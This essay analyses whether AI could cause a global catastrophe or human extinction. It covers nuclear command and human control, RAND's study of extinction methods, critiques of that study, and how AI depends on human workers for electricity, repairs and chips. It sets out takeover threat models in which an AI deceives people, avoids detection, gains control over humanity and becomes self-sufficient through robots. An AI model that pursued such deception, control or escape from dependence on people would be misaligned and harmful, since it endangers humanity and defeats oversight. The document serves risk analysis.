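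The dispute affects whether a nuclear war would count as a global catastrophe. The largest war would directly kill only about 5% of the world's population. If a tenth of the estimated soot reached the stratosphere, the resulting famine would be close to the one in the table's second row, and total deaths would be well over 10%. If the Los Alamos result applied in proportion, only about 6 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere, and direct deaths and famine together would kill roughly 10%. None of the wars in the table would kill 90% of humanity, and RAND judged that even a war using every warhead would probably leave survivors.

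### Commitments on human control

All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States made a joint commitment in 2022, according to SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes the consensus as "broad but loose".

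Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but a week later Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

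On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

The promises are vague because governments have not agreed on what "human control" or "human in the loop" means, as SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) explains. The commitment in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review is fairly broad, requiring a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. But it does not stop AI from helping to prepare the information used in that decision. The American, Chinese and Russian armed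 forces are all adding AI tools that process information for commanders.

Rules on other military uses of AI are weaker. The United States has promoted a voluntary declaration on responsible use since 2023. Separate international summits have produced declarations that China and India have not endorsed. The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment to human control, ideally a binding one. It also proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use, and an end to plans for immediate retaliation.

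### Whether influence would be enough

Sceptics argue that nuclear forces are too cautious to hand control to AI, and they are probably right about the launch decision. No government has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war, and current launch procedures require several people to cooperate. Governments can also limit their own use of AI without waiting for a treaty that would be hard to verify, as *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) recommends. The article adds that AI could improve human oversight. A system that checked alarms against other evidence might well catch a false one.

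This caution does much less to stop an AI from shaping what leaders believe. A president who ordered a launch because of a false report would still have kept every promise about human control. But influencing a leader is much less reliable than controlling the weapons directly. The persuasion experiments involved strangers discussing policy or charity, whereas a leader considering nuclear war has expert advisers and knows that a mistake could kill millions of their own citizens. The officers on duty in 1979 and Petrov in 1983 both doubted the warnings from their machines. These cases are only partly reassuring, because if anyone had made the opposite choice, few people might have survived to record it.

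An AI probably could not reliably start a nuclear war at any given time, but it might make one much more likely during an existing crisis. Leaders would be safer if they had more than a few minutes to decide, because a day of checking may expose a forgery that ten minutes would not.

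## Why killing most people differs from killing everyone

A nuclear war, a pandemic or a very long blackout could kill an enormous number of people, but none would obviously kill everyone. Public debate about AI often blurs this difference. Insiders use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates including 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. But some people use the term to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control, so their numbers are hard to compare.

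Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI able to devastate the world's institutions would still need some further means of killing all the survivors. They separate the probability of a disaster from the probability that humanity outlives it. If F is a dangerous process that AI sets off, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids extinction once F has happened, then the probability of extinction by this route is

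P(F) × (1 − Q)

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either number. For example, if P(F) were 10% and humanity had a 99% chance of surviving F, the probability of extinction would be 0.1%. Showing that P(F) is high doesn't establish anything about Q.

### The problem of survivors

People live in almost every environment on Earth. To cause human extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, adds that people would have to fail to understand and respond to the threat. The review does not treat these obstacles as a guarantee of safety, because some possible catastrophes are too large for people to prevent or withstand now.

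Isolation has saved whole communities. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and as far as historians know nobody there died of it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Distance alone is less reliable, as Covid infected 36 people at a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020.

An attack that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 830,000 people. If they lived in groups of 100 spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, each of the 8,300 groups would have about 16,000 square kilometres to itself, an area larger than Northern Ireland. Real survivors would be less evenly spread, but an attacker who wanted everyone dead would still have to find and kill nearly all of them.

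After killing most people, an AI without robots would have lost most of its ways of acting. Before the attack, it could hire couriers, order parts and deceive technicians. Afterwards, most of those people would be dead, and the rest would have little use for its money. It could not persuade anyone who had no working phone. Survivors who knew what had happened would distrust any message from a computer and might look for the machines the AI was running on. General-purpose robots could search the countryside for survivors and repair each other without human help, so lacking them would limit the AI far more after the attack than before it.

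Some of the survivors might still be followers of the AI. Extinction would require them to die too, and people who had agreed to kill strangers might refuse to die themselves. A human group that wanted everyone dead would have the same problem, even if it didn't care what happened to its AI.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether AI could kill every human being, not whether it would try. They excluded disasters that left survivors. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explained in Scientific American that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They had thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill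 them all.

A single convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, because the team might have missed one. The word "conclusively" also sets a high standard, and a scenario could be alarming without meeting it.

The team examined three methods. The verdicts in the table are based on the passages of the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

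| Method | Verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too scattered |
| Pathogens | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but the team could not rule it out | Isolated communities |
| Gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear | Industrial production on a huge scale, hidden from the authorities |

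The team considered an AI that could launch every nuclear warhead in the world. There would be too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland with radiation. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team expected some people to survive the nuclear winter too.

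Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat and suggests that a designer could probably achieve almost 100% lethality. The report says only that the team could not determine whether extinction was likely. This more cautious wording seems right, since nobody has tested such a design and a very deadly disease would still have to reach people who were hiding from it. Both say that AI would need to take further action against isolated communities.

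The third method came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team did not think that ordinary climate change could cause extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to cooler places, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

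An industry of that size would be hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. A few hundred million tonnes is more than 10,000 times that yearly increase. The project would also need a great many workers, and governments would probably have years to notice and stop it. Killing everyone this way is physically possible, but it would be a poor method for an AI that has to work in secret through people.

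### Four things an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. To cause extinction, an AI would need all four of the following:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
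- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it

A slightly superhuman AI might meet the first three conditions, although it would need to deceive people for much longer than any persuasion experiment has lasted. But it could not meet the fourth without robots, unless it kept enough people alive to do the maintenance. By RAND's standard, then, it could not cause extinction in a single campaign until it had robots or some substitute for them.

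That conclusion is a little too strong, because the fourth condition assumes that the AI must act again after society collapses. This is true of a disease that leaves isolated survivors, but long-lasting gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI had stopped running. That method would require an enormous amount of human labour beforehand, however, so the lack of robots is an obstacle either way. If the AI had only a few helpers, its method would probably leave survivors to deal with, and a method that left none would need a workforce too large to keep unaware of the plan.

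According to the report, a capable attacker might also combine methods, so a disease would not have to be as lethal by itself. This is a fair objection to judging each method separately. But each additional method needs its own materials, helpers and secrecy. If two plots each had a 35% chance of working and their chances were independent, both would work only about 12% of the time, and the discovery of one might expose the other.

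Vermeer thinks the idea that AI could one day kill everyone is not absurd, but opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger. He instead recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful warming gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers.

### Guesses of 90%, 95% and 99%

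In the LessWrong discussion under Gloor's post, the participant who thought an engineered virus could kill most people drew a similar line, though without any formal analysis. This participant guessed that a motivated team of humans could design a virus that killed 90–95% of humanity, but thought killing 99% or more would be much harder and probably impossible until robotics was thoroughly solved. At 95% mortality, 415 million people would survive, five times as many as at 99%.

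The user O O doubted that even the lower figure was achievable. O O expected other AIs to watch for such plots, and developers might reward the AIs that exposed one. If the alternative was extinction, doctors would test vaccines on huge numbers of people as soon as they had them and try treatments they would normally reject. O O also thought that an attacker would have only a short time to act, because AIs would soon be able to detect hidden threats of this kind.

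All of these figures and predictions are guesses. The 90–95% estimate was given without a public argument, and it is far higher than the share of Europeans who died in the Black Death. It was also about a team of humans, so if it is correct, a catastrophe on that scale doesn't require AI.

The defences are uncertain as well. Emergency trials would save time but would not speed up manufacturing. AI monitors would help only if they were reliable and somebody acted on their warnings. The difficulty of going from killing 95% of people to killing 99% is less speculative than either estimate, because it means reaching survivors of the first wave, who now know they are in danger.

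### Taking control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, published a critique of RAND's report a month after it came out. It objected first that RAND had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than its researchers, and had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This objection is a serious problem for any claim about superintelligence in general, but it matters less for a slightly superhuman AI, which would have to work with something close to existing technology. Such an AI might still think of a fourth method.

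The Observatory's main criticism was that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam (the Observatory's figure), about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control of humanity could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. In the later discussion, the Observatory's side added that such an AI could order one part of the population to kill another.

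The Dutch example is an imperfect comparison because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI without robots has no army of its own, so people would have to enforce its orders, and they would need a reason to obey. Gaining lasting control through people is a different problem from killing them all.

If an AI did gain that control, it could get people to carry out mass murder with very simple weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes, clubs and guns murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days, while a radio station urged them on and named targets. But the killers expected to live, and many hoped to take their victims' land or cattle. An AI could use the same method against a large part of humanity by promising safety to the rest. Willing killers would become harder to find as the remaining groups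 realised that their own turn might come, and each round would also kill some of the workers the AI relied on.

An AI with unlimited time would not need to solve that problem, because it could have people build robots first. The Observatory is therefore right that RAND's analysis does not show that humanity is safe from extinction by AI. But the Observatory's argument assumes a long period of AI rule instead of a single attack, and the AI might kill the last people only after general-purpose robots existed. A slightly superhuman AI could make extinction unavoidable before robots exist, without yet being able to carry it out.

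One reader who was otherwise critical of the Observatory's reply agreed that RAND had probably overestimated the need for better robots. The reader thought drones could already do some of the work of spreading a disease, directed by an AI either itself or through people. Drones might replace some helpers at the start, but they would be much less useful against the last survivors, when hardly anyone would be left to keep them running. RAND also allowed for human help instead of robots, so its conclusion about the first stage does not depend on what drones can do.

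### Whether a collapse would kill the survivors

An attacker might not have to hunt down the survivors if hunger, disease and cold killed them. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* examines this possibility for three hypothetical catastrophes. In the mildest, half of humanity dies but buildings, roads and the climate are unharmed. In the next, 90% die in something like a nuclear war, which also wrecks infrastructure and cools the climate. In the worst, 99.99% die and about 800,000 survive, again with widespread damage and a colder climate.

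Rodriguez judged extinction within a generation to be "exceedingly unlikely" in the first case, "very unlikely" in the second and "fairly unlikely" in the third. Survivors could live for a time on food and other goods left by the dead. Rodriguez calls this the grace period and expects it to last one to ten years if the climate is unharmed. That would give people time to learn to farm or fish. Many survivors would already know how to farm, because one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow most of what they eat.

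The skills needed to live off the land depend heavily on the place. More than 100 well-supplied explorers on the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic in the 1840s and died because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. City dwellers who fled to an unfamiliar wilderness might do no better. But for humanity to go extinct, the farmers, fishers and hunters who stayed where they had always lived would have to die too.

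A population can also recover from very few people. Rodriguez estimates that long-term genetic health requires a minimum of between 100 and 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their numbers grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases.

The main reason for optimism is that scattered groups of survivors would each have to die out separately. If each of n groups independently has a probability q of dying out, the probability that all die out is qⁿ. The table uses Rodriguez's deliberately pessimistic assumption that q is 99%, for a world with 8 million survivors.

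| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

The high figures in the last two rows assume that a group of a million people is as likely to disappear as a group of a thousand, which Rodriguez does not find plausible. The low figures have a bigger weakness, which is that they assume each group's survival is independent of the others'. That may hold for a regional drought, but a nuclear winter could ruin harvests across much of the world at once. If there were a 10% chance of a shared disaster that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were.

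An AI that could still act could be such a shared danger. It could attack one group of survivors after another, so the groups' chances of survival would no longer be independent. If the AI had shut down with the power grid, the survivors would face only the ordinary hazards in Rodriguez's calculation.

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left, after at least 99.999% of humanity has died. The estimate is a first attempt based partly on popular books and interviews, and Rodriguez is unsure how often disasters would strike the survivors. Survivors might also avoid each other for fear of infection, which would be reasonable after an engineered pandemic. Avoiding others could keep a group alive at first but later leave it too small to last.

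RAND warns that a small population without modern medicine, industry or stores of food would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity might die out long after the attack. But for nearly all of the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed, it survived with simple tools and no more than a few million people. Survivors of an attack would also have metal, books and domesticated crops. The past is a less reliable guide, though, because they might face a damaged climate and a disease still in circulation.

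## What AI needs people for

An AI that killed most of humanity would also kill many of the people who keep its computers running. How soon it then shut down would depend on what work those people did and how long its machines could run without them.

Self-sufficient AI would not have this problem. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supplies, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on, not just stay switched on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations for the chips.

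If people were still running the power stations when they died, even a very capable AI that knew how to do all this might not get robots there before the grid failed.

### How many people keep AI running

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. But Lee does not dispute Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI.

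Nobody has counted the workers AI depends on, and the answer depends on whom one includes. The International Energy Agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) estimates that 76 million people worked in energy in 2024. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity that year, and a proportional share of those workers would be about 1.1 million. But data centres rely on whole dams and gas pipelines, so they depend on more workers than their share of electricity suggests. Counting everyone whose work they rely on gives a number closer to Cotra's, while the smallest workforce that could keep some AI running would be far smaller.

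The table follows the chain from a running AI back to the mines. The times in the last three rows are rough judgements.

| Link | What people do | Automation in 2026 | Stops without people after | AI feels the loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and fuel | Balance the grid, deliver fuel, repair plants and lines | High in control rooms, low in repair | About a day in most places | One to three days |
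| Data centres | Maintain cooling, replace broken parts | Software works around most faults but cannot replace parts | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| Chip factories and suppliers | Adjust and repair machines, keep materials pure | High for routine production | Hours to days | Years |
| Mines and transport | Dig, load, drive, maintain vehicles | Patchy | Hours to days | Days for fuel, years for chip materials |

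### Electricity and fuel

Electricity supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment. Automatic controls handle small changes, and control-room operators handle the rest, for example by telling power stations to change their output or by rerouting power around a broken line.

A whole state's electricity supply can depend on very few operators. In March 2020 the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs New York's grid, feared that Covid would spread through its control rooms. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) describes how 37 volunteers lived in trailers at its two control centres for eight weeks. They were 31 grid operators, plus managers, maintenance staff and caterers. Seven people were on duty at a time, serving nearly 20 million New Yorkers, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*.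 California's grid operator also isolated its critical staff, Power Magazine reported.

Grid operators work mostly at screens, so a slightly superhuman AI with access to the controls could probably replace them, although NYISO's vice-president of operations compared them to airline pilots in *Wes Yeomans on Staying Calm, Sequestering Operators*. The AI's job would not necessarily be easier with fewer people using the grid. During the lockdown, demand in New York fell so low that voltages tended to rise, and operators had to hold them within safe limits. If most people died suddenly, demand would change even more abruptly.

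Power stations and power lines need many more workers, who do much of their work by hand. The IEA found that employment in electricity rose by 3.9 million over five years, with solar power accounting for half of the new jobs.

In *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, Una estimated how long North American power stations would run with nobody in them. The question was a joke sent to a newspaper column, but Una is an engineer who had spent months in power-station control rooms and who asked nuclear operators and gas experts about their plants.

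| Power station | Time it would run unattended | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | Alarms that nobody answers, or empty coal bunkers |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A problem that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

Coal plants do worst without people because an alarm needs a response every one to three hours on average, and somebody has to push coal onto the conveyor with a bulldozer. Una expected the grid to fail before most of the plants did, with scattered blackouts in four to six hours and most of the United States and Canada without power within a day. Each failure puts more strain on the rest of the grid. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power stations shut down within a few hours, although all of them were staffed. Operators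 managed to separate some working areas from the collapsing grid, and later used one in western New York to restart the rest. With nobody in the control rooms, those areas would probably have lost power too.

These are one engineer's estimates, and they are old. Coal supplied 51% of American electricity when Una was writing and now supplies less than a fifth. Gas has replaced much of it, along with wind and solar, which need no fuel. Still, National Geographic also says that fossil-fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous supply of fuel. Even fully staffed plants break down often. Utility Dive reports that North America's forced outage rate, which measures generation lost to unplanned breakdowns, reached 9.2% in 2025, after rarely exceeding 8% in earlier years.

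Preparation could keep the grid running much longer. Una thought that staff with enough warning could cut off customers they no longer needed to supply, switch off less important alarms and split the grid into islands. Coal plants have perhaps 45 to 60 days of coal in the yard and could make it last six months by running at lower power. Nuclear plants could go a year or more before refuelling. An AI could make the same plans and carry out some of them from a computer, but it couldn't drive an ordinary bulldozer to move the coal, so preparation would help it most at hydroelectric and nuclear stations and least at coal plants.

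### Cooling and repairs in data centres

If the grid fails, a data centre's backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two. Even if it still had power after that, the data centre would need people for other reasons.

Software already handles most of the faults that interrupt AI training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The job was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Automatic systems found and removed many of the faulty servers. When Meta trained an earlier model, the job was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *SIGMA* (2025) reports that the share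 of hardware failures resolved automatically on another cluster rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July.

When a machine fails, the cluster usually carries on without it, but somebody still has to repair it. In the *SIGMA* cluster, repairs had to wait for outside engineers. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 servers, including three spares, that had 17 failures in 55 days. If each failure had permanently disabled a server, the spares would have run out in about ten days.

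Most failures are less serious than that. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training program fixed 73% of failures. Meta's figures work out to 0.84 interruptions per server per year, and if the same share applied, about 0.23 of those would need more than a restart. A typical server holds eight GPUs. As a rough estimate, an unattended data centre would lose about 3% of its chips a year if each of those failures disabled one GPU, or about a fifth in the first year if each disabled a whole server.

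*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM fared worse, with hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If nobody made any repairs, between a fifth and nearly half of the hardware would be out of use after a year.

An AI short of chips could make them last longer by running them slower and cooler. Failures may also become rarer once the worst machines are gone. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times that staff or software kept a server out of a job.

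Cooling could fail much more suddenly, because one broken pump or leaking pipe can affect thousands of chips at once. If the cooling stops, the chips have to shut down within minutes to avoid damage. Only two of the 678 interruptions in Meta's list came from the cooling system, but people were maintaining it. A well-built system with spare pumps might run for weeks or months before something broke that only a person could fix.

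### Chip factories and unwritten know-how

If every chip factory closed tomorrow, AI would keep running almost as before. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years, and chips that are used gently may last far longer. The factories matter if an AI is to survive for decades or grow.

Chip factories would be very hard to restart without the people who run them. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and thousands of people there know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Much of this knowledge exists only in their heads.

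Small gaps in an AI's knowledge of chipmaking could be ruinous because making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps. If each of a thousand steps had a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip undamaged, about 37% of the chips would work. At 99% a step, only about one in 23,000 would. An AI that had learned nearly everything about chipmaking from textbooks might therefore produce almost no working chips.

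Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on what the Taiwanese engineers know, because they want more AI chips than the factories can make. She adds that a sufficiently general AI might read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the remaining staff would be so profitable. The factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and they still need people partly because machines break. They would not necessarily run much faster with nobody in them.

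Lee's thought experiment is a good argument against an AI killing the engineers soon, because it would lose knowledge it had not yet collected. The argument is weaker if the AI has spent years helping them, because it would have seen their maintenance records and answered their questions, and it could ask some of its own. It would still need people to do the repairs and supply ultra-pure water, silicon and hundreds of other materials.

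### Mines and transport

Those materials come from all over the world. Some large mines already use driverless lorries, but people clean and repair them. Lee expects this pattern to continue for a long time, with machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

The remaining 1% takes more people than it seems to because the work is spread out. Lee pointed out that if an industry needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machines get stuck. Others have to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. Cotra suggested that a future AI with millions of robots might need only a few thousand people to fill such gaps, but Lee thought it would take far more.

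An AI would already have its chips, so it could go years without mining, but it would need lorry deliveries within days if its generators ran on diesel.

### What would happen if everyone died at once

Writers on LessWrong have debated an extreme case in which every human suddenly dies and AI inherits everything they built. One user wrote that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI, because the electricity and other infrastructure would fail within days or weeks.

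Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that much of the electricity system would last considerably longer. Solar panels need hardly any attention, and Gwern thought that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. AIs that planned ahead could also stockpile energy, shut the grid down in a controlled way and use any robots and internet-connected machines they could take over. Gwern pointed to an Amazon data centre beside a nuclear power station and asked why an AI there should care about the rest of the grid.

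Gwern argued that chips would not run out quickly either. They have a working half-life of several decades, especially when idle, and millions of new ones would be in warehouses or in transit. The AIs would need only one working site to rebuild from. The other user accepted that the infrastructure might last for months, but still thought an AI would need a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people.

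Gwern is right that a grid failure would not stop every computer, but some of the examples are weaker than they sound. Una's nuclear operators expected a plant to run unattended for a week at most. Most nuclear stations also shut down automatically when they lose their connection to the grid, so the AI beside the reactor would probably still depend on the grid. The generators Gwern mentioned, which turn the heat of radioactive decay into electricity, do run for decades, but the one on NASA's Perseverance rover produces about 110 watts, and a single Nvidia B200 chip can draw 1,000.

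Solar power is a much better candidate. The world's data centres used an average of about 47 gigawatts in 2024, so a thousandth of them would need about 47 megawatts. A solar farm with a peak output of about 200 megawatts could supply that on average, if it had enough batteries to cover the nights. Many farms are that large, but most of them feed the grid and switch off when the grid fails. The AI would need somebody to connect one directly to a data centre, preferably before the catastrophe.

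### Byrnes's two robots

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a separate exchange that an AI could start again with much less than a data centre. In his example, everyone is dead and one AI remains, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and running on one chip. It has a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scrap and repair each other. Solar cells last 30 years and the world is full of abandoned chips, so the AI can expand slowly.

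The person arguing with Byrnes had predicted that the power stations would break within weeks or months, leaving the AI without electricity. Byrnes replied that the example included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The other person had missed this, and then agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, though "painfully and slowly".

Byrnes's case assumes two robots. That is too few to count as general-purpose robots in the sense used here, but each would need most of a person's practical abilities. They would have to break into buildings, carry equipment, wire up panels and make spare parts. Byrnes notes that students have built teleoperated robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. But those robots worked indoors, with people nearby to pick them up when they fell over.

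Reliability would matter enormously at the start. Suppose an AI has two robots, each of which breaks down once a week on average and takes the other a day to mend. Each time one breaks, there is about a 13% chance that the other will break before finishing the repair, which would end the project. The chance that this has happened reaches 50% after about three weeks. If each robot breaks down only once a year, reaching 50% takes more than a century. Lee's main worry about humanoid robots is that they may need repair after days of use, whereas a human body can work for decades. An AI with 50 robots would be much less likely to fail this way.

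The example also assumes that a brilliant AI fits on one chip. One B200 chip running day and night would need about 15 ordinary solar panels and a battery. An AI that needed a thousand chips, as a large model serving many users may today, would need a small solar farm and a cooling system before the robots did any other work.

Byrnes concedes that the AI would take a long time to make new chips, but thinks it could use simpler methods than today's. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. An electron beam can draw even finer patterns with much simpler equipment. This is too slow to be profitable, but an AI with no competitors could fill square kilometres of warehouses with such machines. An AI therefore might not have to copy the existing supply chain. But it would need a large robot workforce to build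 and run the warehouses, so electron beams would only help an AI that had already got through the dangerous early stage.

### Whether better software could replace lost chips

Another participant in the debate with Gwern thought software progress would make losing infrastructure matter less. If AI programs keep needing less computing power for the same work, a few surviving chips could eventually do what a whole industry's chips did before. The participant expected the AI to need the old hardware for only weeks or months.

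A simple formula shows what this would take. Let f be the share of chips that still have power, g the yearly rate at which software becomes more efficient, and d the yearly rate at which chips fail. After t years, the AI's usable computing power, as a share of what it had before, is

f × exp((g − d)t)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about six each year, which makes g equal to ln 6, or 1.79. A d of 0.1 means that about 10% of the chips fail each year, which is within the range the data-centre figures suggest. With these values, if only a thousandth of the chips keep power, the AI needs ln 1,000 / (1.79 − 0.1), or about four years, to make up for the loss.

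| Efficiency gain per year | Chip failure rate, d | Time to recover from a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 0.1 | 1.8 years |
| Sixfold | 0.1 | 4.1 years |
| Sixfold | 0.6 (IBM's worst rate, with no repairs) | 5.8 years |
| Twofold | 0.1 | 11.6 years |
| Twofold | 0.6 | 74 years on paper, but no chips would be left |
| None | Any | Never |

The result depends much more on how fast software becomes more efficient than on how fast the chips fail, and the rate of software improvement is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had suitable data on only three families of models, and their estimates range from no gain to a 50-fold gain each year. They also measured the computing power needed to train a model, whereas a stranded AI would first need to reduce the computing power needed to run the model it had.

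Four years is probably too short an estimate, even if the sixfold figure is right. The gains came while companies were buying far more hardware and employing thousands of human researchers. Finding better methods takes experiments, and an AI with a thousandth of the chips could run far fewer experiments and far fewer copies of itself as researchers. Efficiency may also improve more slowly at small scales, a possibility that Ho and colleagues raise but did not have the data to test.

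But the AI might not need to recover all its computing power. The cautious version of Karnofsky's calculation had about 3 million copies running at once, and a thousandth of that is still 3,000 expert workers. They could do a great deal of planning, but they would need people to replace a pump, however much their software improved.

### The first thing to fail

Electricity would fail first. If everyone died without warning, and no AI had prepared for it, most of the grid would probably go down within about a day, and backup generators would run out of fuel a day or two later. Most of the world's AI would be off by the end of the week, even though almost all of its chips would still work.

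An AI that had prepared could do better, particularly if it controlled the grid's computers and had a data centre with its own solar or hydroelectric supply. It might keep a small part of its computing power running for months or years. But it would still need ordinary repairs, and a single fault, such as a leaking cooling pipe or a failed power converter, could shut down the whole site if nobody was there to fix it.

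If a catastrophe left survivors, some of them would be workers the AI needs. If 90% of the world's energy workers died, about 7.6 million would remain, enough to run a much smaller grid if they were in the right places and willing to work. But they might not have the right skills. Una doubted that a nuclear plant could refuel if the country lost 90% of its nuclear technicians and engineers, because refueling takes so many specialists.

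## Whether dependence on people would restrain an AI

An AI that expected to shut down within a week of killing everyone would have a strong reason not to do it. AI Impacts built an argument on this in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, where TAI means transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The post answers a 2022 remark by Yudkowsky that losing a conflict with such an AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

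1. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to pursue them.
2. It can keep running only while people supply its electricity, repair its machines and make its chips.
3. Killing everyone before it can replace those people would therefore be suicide, and would defeat its own goals.

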